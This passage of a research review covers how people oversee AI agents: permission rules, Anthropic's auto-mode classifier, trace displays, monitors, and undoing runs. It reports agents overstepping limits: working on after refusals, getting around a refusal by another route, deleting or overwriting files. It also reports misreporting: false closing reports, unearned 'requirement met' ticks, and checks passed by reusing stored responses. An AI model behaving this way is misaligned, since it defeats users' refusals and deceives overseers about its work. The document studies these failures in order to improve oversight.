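People often write rules that permit too much. Anthropic found in June 2026 that about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule to allow certain commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run practically any code. Yan suggests that the system could propose narrower rules based on past decisions. For example, after the traveller approved several emails to their manager, it might offer to allow messages to that person while still asking about anyone new. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline, so the user should confirm such a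 rule before it takes effect.

Any rule also depends on software recognising which actions it covers. When Yan had a model classify 120 tools from their descriptions, "never" rules based on its labels would have missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly blocked 4% of the rest. Passing uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

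### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, so the user can let it work there without approving each action. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. However, Anthropic notes that each new capability has to be configured, and that any task requiring access to the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

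The Lisbon agent could compare flights in a sandbox, but booking one affects the outside world. A prepaid card holding €900 would protect the payment in a similar way. The agent could still book the wrong hotel, but the card would limit the loss without the agent having to ask the traveller anything. The harm from an email is harder to limit.

### Letting a model judge routine actions

Claude Code used to ask before every file change and command by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in March 2026, in which a model makes most of these decisions. It became generally available in July and the default for new sessions on several plans in August. An action passes through up to three stages, as Anthropic explains:

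1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead immediately. So do actions covered by the user's own narrow rules, but auto mode sets aside rules that would allow arbitrary code.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the developer can review them through version control, which records changes to the code.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow the action. It makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, and reasons more carefully only about the actions it has flagged.

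The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve an action it shouldn't. It checks whether the user authorised the action itself, not just whether the action relates to their goal. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise the agent to delete versions of the code stored on a shared server.

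The two-step decision greatly reduces unnecessary blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. Among 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the quick step alone blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, compared with 0.4% for both steps together. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, the share missed rose from 6.6% with the quick step alone to 17% with both. The 17% represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

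Auto mode did far better than people at catching the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%) and did no worse in longer sessions. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker because people chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

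In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which shares its title with Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to click "OK". But Willison points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Michael and Roesner object that users often have little idea how automatic reviewers make decisions and little influence over those decisions. Users can change which services auto mode trusts and which actions it blocks, which partly addresses this objection. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and accepts that auto mode may be worse for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

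The results also come from cases that had a right answer. No classifier can determine whether the traveller would rather pay €40 more for a quieter hotel. Software could check that the total is under €900 and that the email goes only to the manager, leaving the traveller to decide whether they want this booking.

Hossain and colleagues propose a similar division of work. Their monitoring software flagged 107 of 120 actions that broke a user's restrictions and five of 120 that did not. When it also blocked actions automatically, one agent caused an unauthorised effect in six of 120 test runs, down from 52, and completed 100 legitimate tasks, down from 104. When the record was incomplete, blocking every uncertain action disrupted legitimate work much more. They suggest sending those uncertain actions to a person, with a clear statement of what evidence is missing.

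### What a refusal means

After a user refuses an action, the agent may look for another way to reach the same goal. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode returns the decision to the user.

When a user refuses an action, the agent may try another approach that conflicts with the user's reason for refusing. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that they had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still within the limits they had tried to set. If the traveller refuses to pay because the hotel is too far from the venue, the agent might conclude that the booking site was the problem and reserve the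 same hotel through another site. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach. The traveller could then reject either the booking site or the hotel at the payment prompt.

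## What a user needs to see while an agent works

A permission prompt covers a single action. For the rest of the run, users have to notice a problem before they can redirect the agent. If the Lisbon agent starts comparing hotels for the wrong week, a traveller who hasn't seen the dates won't know to press stop.

A display can show what an agent is doing, whether it is making progress, and whether its work is right. For example, an agent comparing hotels is stuck if it has opened the same six pages three times. An agent that is making progress can still get the task wrong, such as by booking cheap hotels close to the conference venue for the wrong week. Users can easily mistake seeing what the agent is doing for evidence that its work is right.

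### Lists, diagrams and storylines

Many agents list their actions as they go. In Magentic-UI, a column of text describes the plan and each action, while a second panel shows the browser live and stores screenshots at regular intervals. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. Users can also collapse a group of actions into a short summary, so someone returning to the task can read the summaries and expand only the ones they doubt.

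Earlier designers tried showing the work as a diagram instead. For *WaitGPT*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people who analysed data with ChatGPT, which hid its code by default and showed only a percentage. Seven of them hardly ever opened the code while the model was writing it. WaitGPT turned the code into a diagram as the model wrote it, with a node for each operation on the data. Users could open a node to inspect or change it. The 12 people who tried WaitGPT said it made errors easier to spot and gave them more confidence in the results.

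Some analyses follow several lines of inquiry at once, which makes them hard to draw as one flow of operations. *AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the storyline chart for these analyses. A storyline chart draws each character in a story as a line and brings the lines together when characters meet. In AdaLens, each line represents a column of the dataset instead, and time runs from left to right. Each line of inquiry has a card showing its plan and status, which becomes a summary when the work is done. Each symbol on the card represents a finding, and the column lines show which columns that finding used. Clicking on a finding opens the code, charts and output behind it.

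The designers considered a tree or flow diagram, but these imply dependencies that a run may not have. An ordinary timeline would not have shown when the same data appeared in separate findings.

Users can also steer from the storyline. A sports analyst exploring a basketball game marked two columns of ball coordinates as uninteresting, and they disappeared from later rounds of the analysis. Another analyst paused two new plans, read them, and ended the one that seemed less useful.

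In a separate study, 12 students gave AdaLens an average of 87 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. When free to explore, 11 of them returned to earlier findings and examined the data or evidence behind them. But the study had no comparison interface and the set tasks lasted only 15 minutes, so the results are weak evidence of how well AdaLens works in the long runs it is meant for. Four students wanted less clutter, and one of the analysts said it was easy to "get lost in the middle" when related results were far apart.

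### Several agents at once

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents each running agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. Users can open a desk to see the agent's task, files and trace. The trace comes in four versions: a feed that separates reasoning from tool use, a chart of how the agent spent its time, the commands it ran, and a technical log of its calls to the model. The time chart is the most useful for judging progress, because an agent that has spent 40 minutes on one command probably needs attention.

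Eight people answered questions about finished runs, using AgentGUI for one run and the agent's standard dashboard for another. They averaged 90 seconds per question and 93% accuracy with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. One participant's score of 50% on the dashboard explains part of the accuracy gap. The questions covered details such as which files the agent had produced, and the quiz included directions on where to look. The study is good evidence that AgentGUI helps people find out what an agent did, but it did not test whether they would notice a mistake without being asked about it.

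In AgentGUI, a second model called a manager does some of the checking. It splits the task into criteria, looks in the trace and files for evidence that each is met, and sends the agent back if something is missing. The researchers tested it on small models that had to produce 15 files from a simulated patient's records. One audit by the manager raised completion from 44% to 78% for one model and from 92% to 98% for the largest. Completion counted only whether the files existed, not whether their contents were right. Some of the gain may have come from giving the agent a second try.

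### Waiting a minute or two

Many runs are too short for the user to start something else but too long to watch comfortably. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, but watching felt like a waste of time and most found the trace unreadable. One regularly missed the end of a run despite looking out for it.

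The prototype Sidecar adds a second chat beside the agent's. It reads the agent's trace and code as they arrive and shows cards with decisions that the user's prompt left open. For example, if an agent building a web page for a shared dinner chose a formula for the number of dishes, Sidecar would show that formula with the code behind it. Other cards suggest ideas to explore. Sidecar shows more cards when the user has a longer wait. Users can think aloud in Sidecar because it cannot change the agent's work.

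Sixteen people made videos or small web tools with and without Sidecar. Their typical wait was about 75 seconds. With Sidecar, they spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs, down from 35%, and felt more involved in what the agent was doing. While the agent was still running, six people discovered decisions they did not want. But the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7.

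Some of that effort went on cards that did not suit their reader. A designer with no coding background saw decisions about an algorithm, but wanted to know where the agent had got its spacing and fonts. Many participants also said they had watched Sidecar instead of the agent's code, which is a risk if Sidecar misses something. The study did not measure whether the finished videos and tools were better.

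### What people miss in a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether people can tell from an agent's trace that its work is right. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

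The mistakes were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three users noticed, and none of them then got the right figure. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, where residents pay a different price, and only two people noticed. In the pizza order, the user believed a log that recorded three items going into the basket, when the basket held two.

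People found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked closely at it only if the final answer seemed odd. One person saw that the agent was not using the official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

The second study tested three shorter displays of finished runs. A flowchart showed the main actions in order. A cited summary explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. A specification listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, without describing the process. For the Lisbon trip, the requirements would include two nights and a total under €900, while the assumptions might include hand luggage only and a departure from the nearest airport.

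| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each display came with its own set of three questions, so some of the difference may be due to harder questions. But participants' explanations are consistent with the figures. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps and leaves out the details where the errors were. With the specification, people instead lost track of how the agent had reached its answer, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other displays.

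### More confidence without more accuracy

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. The new display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and listed the agent's assumptions. Clicking any of these took the user to the relevant highlighted text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, half of which were wrong. They used the ordinary Magentic-UI trace for four answers and the new display for the other four, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

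| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The new display made people faster at recognising errors, but the published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

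The change in confidence matters because doubt can prompt people to check an answer. With the ordinary trace, people felt less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, and a traveller who felt unsure might open the booking and check the dates. With the new display, people were about equally confident in both, so their confidence no longer helped them tell which answers to check. These figures rest on only 11 accepted errors per display, and the 95% interval for the increase in confidence only just excludes zero. If the effect is real, though, a tedious trace may be safer than a clear display that leaves the same errors in place. Much of the evidence for WaitGPT comes from asking people only about their confidence, and a study that did the same here would have counted the new display as a success.

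The researchers suspect that the green ticks were partly to blame. They had prepared the display by hand from the agent's trace, so it showed a tick even when the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement. Participants could also search the web, and many did the task themselves. That may have hidden a difference between the displays that would appear among people with less time or patience.

### Linking claims to evidence

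A tick marking a step as done is more useful if it is based on something other than the agent's own report. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who wanted to see plans, tool use and intermediate results but doubted the agents' summaries of them. They had some reason for doubt, since the closing reports that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined left out most of what the agents had done. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that a model's explanations may not reflect the process that produced its behaviour, so the reasoning an agent displays may not be reliable evidence either.

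In response, Yan and colleagues built VibeTrace, which bases its display on recorded actions, such as commands and code changes. In a controlled study, people understood runs and diagnosed errors more accurately and quickly with it than with ordinary logs. This result was better than that of the redesigned Magentic-UI display, possibly because explaining a failure is easier than deciding whether a plausible answer contains an error.

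Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tried to automate part of the search. They asked whether a monitor, meaning a model that reviews an agent's work, could pick out the decisions a user ought to verify and find the evidence for them. They built three benchmarks from software projects, each with 100 cases:

- SpecGAP removes several conditions from the description of a task. The monitor has to find places where the code settles something that the shortened description leaves open, such as how to score unanswered questions in a test.
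- SilentSwap changes five behaviours in the code so that they no longer match the description, although the project's existing tests still pass. One example replaces exact matching of answers with similarity of meaning, which changes what a score stands for.
- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The monitor sees only what came before the objection.

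The Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph method reorganises the material before the monitor judges it. Software splits the material into pieces of evidence, keeps the source of each one, and groups the pieces into behaviours. In a session record, a behaviour consists of what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it reported back. In code, it consists of a condition, an operation and a result. The software then groups related behaviours and links the groups. The monitor reads the parts relevant to the task and can trace each one to its source. No language model helps build the graph, so a false claim by the agent remains visible as a claim, next to the record of what the agent did.

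The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The table gives their average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the original material and with the graph.

| Benchmark | Finding the evidence: original | Finding the evidence: graph | Identifying the issue: original | Identifying the issue: graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
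| SilentSwap | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The graph helped every model find evidence on every benchmark. It helped less with working out what the evidence meant, where a few models gained nothing or did slightly worse. The monitor also found evidence less often in longer records. Among three of the models, it found at least one relevant piece of evidence in 67% of FeedbackTrace cases for the shortest third of records and 42% for the longest third. The graph recovered about 11 percentage points of that loss.

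Sun and colleagues also connected the method to Codex and tried it on five research tasks based on known problems. In one, the checks of an online service had passed only because the agent had reused stored responses instead of contacting the service. In another, a new method had beaten the old one after a search with a different budget. Codex told the user about the problem in all five cases with the review and in none without it. Five selected cases can't show how often the review would help or raise a false alarm in ordinary work. The experiments tested models, so they don't show whether people who receive these findings make better decisions.

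### When more detail makes things worse

One objection to all these displays is that users already have too much to read. Pu and colleagues cite earlier work in which long reasoning traces made people perform worse and misjudge how well they had done. In the user studies for *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning as harder to understand than summaries or explanations of it. But summaries tend to leave out details like the wrong date or the estimated price, so users can again miss them.

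Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that the amount of detail matters less than how the display organises it. A list of requirements and assumptions gives the user a few things to check and leads directly to the evidence for each. It can also show things that a list of actions cannot, such as a price the agent looked for but never found. AdaLens's designers reached a similar conclusion, favouring plans, findings and data columns over a complete low-level record.

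The evidence for this reply is mixed so far. The specification did best in the second study, but the third found no improvement in catching errors, and some participants still felt overwhelmed. The list also has to leave things out, because an agent makes many assumptions when it books a trip, and a traveller who has to read 40 of them is no better off than with the original trace. Someone has to decide which ones matter, and that depends on the user. For example, the assumption that the traveller will bring only hand luggage is trivial to someone who packs light but can ruin the trip for someone who needs to check a bag.

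People also change their minds about what result they want. In the first study, some added items to an order after seeing the menu, and one decided that five of the six recipes were "probably good enough". A display that checks the result against the original request would mark the new order as a mistake and the recipe list as incomplete. Several participants in the third study wanted to edit the requirements and assumptions directly and have the agent act on the changes.

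## Stopping, correcting and undoing a run

Suppose the Lisbon agent has misread the conference website and is choosing a hotel for the wrong week. It has picked a flight but has not paid for anything. A traveller who notices the mistake can pause the run, type a new instruction, take over the browser, or return to a saved state. These options differ in what they leave unchanged.

| What the traveller does | What changes | What stays in place |
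|---|---|---|
| Pauses the run | The agent stops acting | The wrong dates, the flight choice, the list of hotels and any half-filled form |
| Types "The conference is a week later" | The request the agent is working from | The flight choice and the old dates in the hotel search form, until the agent replaces them |
| Takes over the browser and corrects the dates | The page on the screen | The agent's plan and notes, which may still contain the old dates |
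| Returns to the state saved after Check dates | The flight choice and the list of hotels disappear | The wrong dates, which are part of the saved state |

Pausing is the safest option, but it corrects nothing, and the traveller may lose a fare the airline was holding. After any of the other three, the agent's record of the task may no longer match the real web pages, files and bookings, and this mismatch causes many failed corrections.

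### New instructions in the middle of a run

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested how well agents adapt to a new instruction. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on test versions of a discussion forum, a code-hosting service, a map, an online shop and a shop's management system. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task as an opening request and a later message, in three versions:

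- An addition supplies a missing detail, such as "I need to land before noon."
- A revision corrects a mistake, such as "Sorry, I meant two nights, not three."
- A retraction drops a condition, such as "It doesn't have to be a direct flight."

The opening request and the message together always meant the same as the original task, so the researchers could check the result against a known answer.

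The researchers simulated the interruptions. The agent first carried out the initial request to the end. The researchers then replayed the first 60% of its actions, inserted the message, and let it continue. If the first run took 20 actions, the message arrived after the twelfth.

The table shows how often each model achieved what the user finally wanted, first without the message and then with it. The percentages come from the paper's counts of successes and failures. The appendix captions swap two categories, so the percentages follow the definitions in the main text.

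| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

The models clearly used the messages, especially revisions, without which they almost always failed. They did better without a retraction, probably because a result that meets an extra condition often satisfies the looser request too.

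Even the best model completed only slightly more than half of the tasks, but the interruption may not be the cause. No agent in the experiment received the full request from the start, so the results don't show how many of these tasks the models would have failed without the interruption. All six models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better.

Another of the paper's tests, which gives a rough indication of how interruptions affect an agent, split the same final request across three messages of different types. Opus 4.5 completed 42% of these tasks, compared with 52% to 55% after a single message. DeepSeek fell to 21%, from between 26% and 30%, while Haiku and Sonnet did about as well as with a single message. Some agents may therefore handle one complete correction better than several small ones. A traveller who has spotted three problems might do better to pause the run and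 describe them all in one message.

One failed run shows how an agent can accept a correction without carrying it out. The task was to compare the walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Partway through, the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, an art museum there. The agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong route. In a successful run, the agent changed the field and recalculated the route before answering. The Lisbon agent could make the same mistake by acknowledging the new dates but leaving the old ones in the hotel site's search form. The traveller should check the form rather than rely on the agent's reply.

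Most successful recoveries came within about ten actions of the message, so waiting much longer for an agent to adapt seldom helps. Recovery also took more work for some models than others. Haiku wrote 44% more text on average after an addition than in runs without one, while Opus wrote 8% more.

The evidence on timing is less reliable. Opus did better when the message came 80% of the way through the run than at 20% (57% compared with 47%), while DeepSeek did worse (24% compared with 30%). Zou and colleagues conclude that stronger models can reuse their earlier work, while that work hinders weaker models. But their table gives Haiku and DeepSeek identical results at three of the four positions, and Haiku's figure at the 60% position contradicts the main results. This looks like a copying error, and it removes part of the support for their conclusion.

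In the simulation, messages also always arrived between actions, but a real user may press stop during one, such as while the agent is submitting a form.

### Changing only the steps that remain

*Plover* divides the plan into completed and pending steps, and a correction can change only the pending ones. The completed steps remain as a record of what the agent did, even if it did the wrong thing. A traveller who discovers at step 5 that the dates are wrong therefore can't rewrite the completed step "Check dates". Plover would instead add new steps to open the conference website again and repeat the flight search.

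Repairs come in three sizes. A local edit changes one step, such as which filter to apply on the hotel site. A regional patch changes a short sequence, such as both hotel steps. A full replan reorganises all the remaining steps. Plover's planner aims for the smallest change that will work and shows it beside the current plan. The agent continues only after the user approves the change. Users can ask for a repair by typing, editing the plan or marking a screenshot.

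Plover can also propose a repair when a run stalls. In early testing, most of the six participants had trouble judging whether the agent was making progress, particularly when it repeated actions that barely changed the screen. They expected the system to detect this for them. If the agent repeats a sequence of actions and each screenshot is almost the same as the one before, Plover stops the step, marks it as failed and proposes a recovery step with a short explanation. It requires both signs because repetition alone could be a sensible second try, and an unchanged screen could be a page that is slow to load. This rule would miss an agent that kept reopening the same six hotel pages, because the screen would change each time.

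To test the repairs, the researchers chose 38 difficult tasks in web browsers and office programs, all of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reportedly failed. Without help, Plover completed 12, partly completed 10 and failed 16. The first author then reran the 26 tasks it hadn't fully completed and stepped in when something went wrong. Plover completed 17 of these, partly completed 6 and failed 3, with an average of 2.04 interventions per task. Each intervention took less than half a minute.

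The first author knew the system well and could judge when and how to step in, so the paper treats the result as an upper bound on what such repairs can achieve. Running a task a second time may also have helped, even without the repair. All 38 tasks had previously been reported as failures, yet 12 succeeded on Plover's first run without intervention. Some of the other 26 might have succeeded on another unaided run, but the researchers did not try one.

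Repairs worked best when the fault was confined to one place, such as a click on the wrong menu. They worked badly when an early planning mistake had affected several dependent steps, as in two of the three tasks that still failed.

### Taking over the browser

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft prototype that combines several forms of control. After planning with the agent and accepting the plan, the user can pause the run at any time and click or type directly in the agent's browser. The agent gives up control as soon as the user steps in. This helps when a website requires proof that the visitor is human, or when choosing a seat is easier than describing one.

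After each action, the model in charge of the run checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works. If a new plan is needed, the model sends it to the user for approval. Separate action guards control which actions need the user's approval. Developers label each type of action by whether the user can reverse it. Scrolling goes ahead immediately, uploading a file always needs approval, and a second model judges uncertain cases, such as clicking a button.

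Handing control back to the agent is the tricky part, because the user has changed the page without updating the plan. Magentic-UI asks users to tell the agent what they changed. Plover doesn't yet add manual changes to its plan. If the traveller picks a hotel by hand and then resumes the run, the plan might still list "Choose hotel" as unfinished, and the agent might pick a different one.

In Mozannar and colleagues' 12-person study with the pizza order, tuna recipes and aquarium passes, participants took over when the agent was slow or wrong, but also when they wanted to make a choice themselves or look at something that interested them. Most tried to change the plan during a run, with mixed success. One complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do" and did not adapt to a new option.

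Four participants wanted to change a step the agent had already finished and rerun the task from there, particularly when the mistake had happened while they were not watching. Plover does not allow this because its steps are fixed. Cocoa comes closer by letting users correct a finished step's output before later steps use it.

Four participants similarly wanted the permission prompts to let them change the plan, as a third choice besides approving or refusing an action. Six thought that adding an item to a shopping basket did not need approval, though participants did want to approve payments and emails. Some also found it excessive to have to approve a plan change they had requested themselves.

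The interface scored 75 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only five of the 12 participants said they would like to use it frequently. The study didn't compare the interface with another version, so it can't show whether taking over led to better results.

### What a simulated user can show

To estimate how much a person can help an agent, Mozannar and colleagues had a language model play the user. The agent worked on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks can require web searches, reading files and running code. The agent and the simulated user both ran on GPT-4o, but the simulated user also had a human-written solution plan for each question. It was told to guide the agent without giving away the answer. It commented on the agent's plan, replied to requests for help, and supplied an answer if the agent finished without one.

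Accuracy rose from 30.3% without the simulated user to 51.9% with it. The agent asked for help in 10% of tasks, but those requests were only part of the help it received. The simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, and the written plans often contained the answer. The simulated user also revealed the answer in about 6% of the tasks that the agent finished. If all the answers it supplied or revealed were right, and the agent would otherwise have failed those tasks, they would account for the whole gain, though the true share is probably smaller.

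Another simulated user ran on o4-mini, a stronger model, and had no written plans. With this user, accuracy rose to 42.6%, and the agent asked for help in 4.3% of tasks. This user had no solution to reveal, but some of the improvement may have come from letting a stronger model answer the question.

Experiments like these can show whether an agent can use good advice and how often it asks for it, but not whether real users would have the same information, notice that the agent needed it, or reply promptly while busy with something else. Mozannar and colleagues call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user could step in at any time. That is true only of users who are as knowledgeable and attentive as the simulated one. The experiment also didn't test interruptions, since the simulated user gave input only when the system requested it.

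### Returning to an earlier step

Developers already have tools for changing an earlier step in an agent's run and continuing from there. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) presents AGDebugger, which displays the messages that cooperating agents send each other. A developer can pause the run and send a new message to one agent or all of them. The developer can also return to an earlier message, edit it and let the agents continue from that point. An overview of the whole exchange helps developers find the right message in a long run.

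*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) adapts the debugger, a programming tool that stops a program at chosen points called breakpoints, for use with agents. It can stop an agent before and after each model query and each tool call. At each stop, the developer can edit the prompt, the model's reply, the tool call or its result. If the Lisbon agent's tool returned the wrong dates, for example, a developer could replace them and see whether the rest of the run came out right. AgentStepper also saves a copy of the code after each tool call, so the developer can trace a change to the action that caused it.

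In a study of 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates, half used AgentStepper and half read ordinary logs. The AgentStepper group found the bug behind a failed run in six of ten attempts, compared with two of 12 for the other group. In one of these runs, the saved copies showed that a tool had reported success without changing the code. The AgentStepper group also reported less frustration, at 2.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.4. But the groups scored almost the same, 67% and 64%, on questions about what an agent had done and why.

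Participants worked with recordings of finished runs, so the study supports AgentStepper as a way to read a run but did not test live editing. A model can also respond differently to the same prompt, so when a developer edits a step and the rerun goes better, the edit may not be the reason.

### Saved states in coding agents

Many coding agents offer a simpler way to undo changes. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves the state of the code before each user prompt, and a menu lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both. An hour of work on one prompt therefore adds only one restore point, saved before the work began. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, the company's agent instead saves at milestones such as a finished feature. A user who goes back too far can also move forward again.

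Restoring only the files or only the conversation can create another mismatch. The conversation may still contain the agent's report of changes that are no longer in the files, or the files may contain changes that the agent has no record of making. The coding tool Kiro avoids this by restoring both together, according to its documentation. Kiro also lets users fork a conversation, which starts a new session from an earlier point and leaves the files alone. In Anthropic's toolkit for developers who build on Claude Code, rewinding restores the files but keeps the whole conversation, which has the advantage of leaving the agent with a record of what went wrong.

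The documentation also reveals several gaps in what users can restore:

- **Shell commands.** Claude Code tracks changes that the agent makes with its file-editing tools. It does not track files that the agent changes or deletes by running a command.
- **Helper agents.** Restoring a saved state in Claude Code usually leaves the edits of any helper agents in place.
- **Runs without approvals.** Tabnine's command-line agent makes no saved states when the user has turned on automatic approval for all actions. Users who no longer check actions beforehand therefore can't use this feature to reverse them afterwards.
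- **Remote agents.** Cursor stores its saved states on the user's own computer. A reply on its forum, in *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, explains that the restore button does not appear for agents that run in the cloud.
- **Databases.** Replit saves the contents of the database but does not restore them unless the user asks. It never automatically restores the production database, which holds the data of a published app.

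A user who clicks "restore" after a bad run may therefore undo only some of the agent's changes. Anthropic and Cursor both tell users to keep permanent history in Git, the standard version control program, rather than in saved states.

### Damaged files and a file system built for agents

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* shows how serious these gaps can be. It covers 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Among the cases of harm and the attack demonstrations, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords. In 42%, the damage reached beyond the project folder.

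Where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of cases involved permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. These figures don't show how often agents cause serious damage, because people are more likely to post about a disaster than a small mishap. Users can't count on the agent to tell them that something needs undoing. In 68% of cases where the agent's reaction was clear, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% it gave a false account.

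Git would not have prevented all of these losses. It tracks only selected files within a project, and developers often tell it to ignore large files and files with passwords. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete.

The researchers built an alternative called YoloFS, a file system that sits between the agent and the user's real files. It works in three stages:

1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS stores any changes separately, so the original files stay as they were, but the agent sees the files as if the changes had gone through.
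2. YoloFS saves the new state and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier state and try another approach.
3. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and decides whether to apply them to the real files. The agent cannot make that decision.

YoloFS tracks changes to the files themselves, so it covers changes made by shell commands and changes to files outside the project, which most saved states miss. It also records abandoned attempts, so an agent that went back to an earlier state by mistake can return to its later work.

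The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly did damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it took the damage for a normal part of the job. For instance, one script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original.

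The user could still have rejected the changes in those three tasks, because YoloFS had not yet applied them, but the experiment did not test whether users would. The projects were also only 10 to 41 lines long, so a missing file was easy to spot. In a large project, a user would face a much longer list of changes at the end and might approve it after a quick look, as people often do with permission prompts.

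YoloFS may reduce the number of prompts users have to answer. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and succeeded about equally often either way. Fewer responses were needed because YoloFS let the agent work freely inside the project and prompted the user only about access to files elsewhere.

### Where undo ends

YoloFS can hold back a change to a file because nothing outside the computer depends on it yet. Emails and payments have effects outside the computer that may not be reversible. Suppose the Lisbon agent has emailed the manager an itinerary with the wrong dates and the traveller's passport number. Deleting the message from the traveller's sent folder doesn't delete the manager's copy. A second email can correct the dates, but the manager may already have seen the passport number. An agent's reading of a password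 can't be undone either, so YoloFS lets users require permission before an agent reads a sensitive file.

A payment can be reversed only as far as the seller's terms allow. If the agent has paid €550 for a flight and €320 for a hotel, and only the hotel offers free cancellation, the traveller can recover €320 at most. The hotel has to issue the refund as a new transaction, which may take days to arrive.

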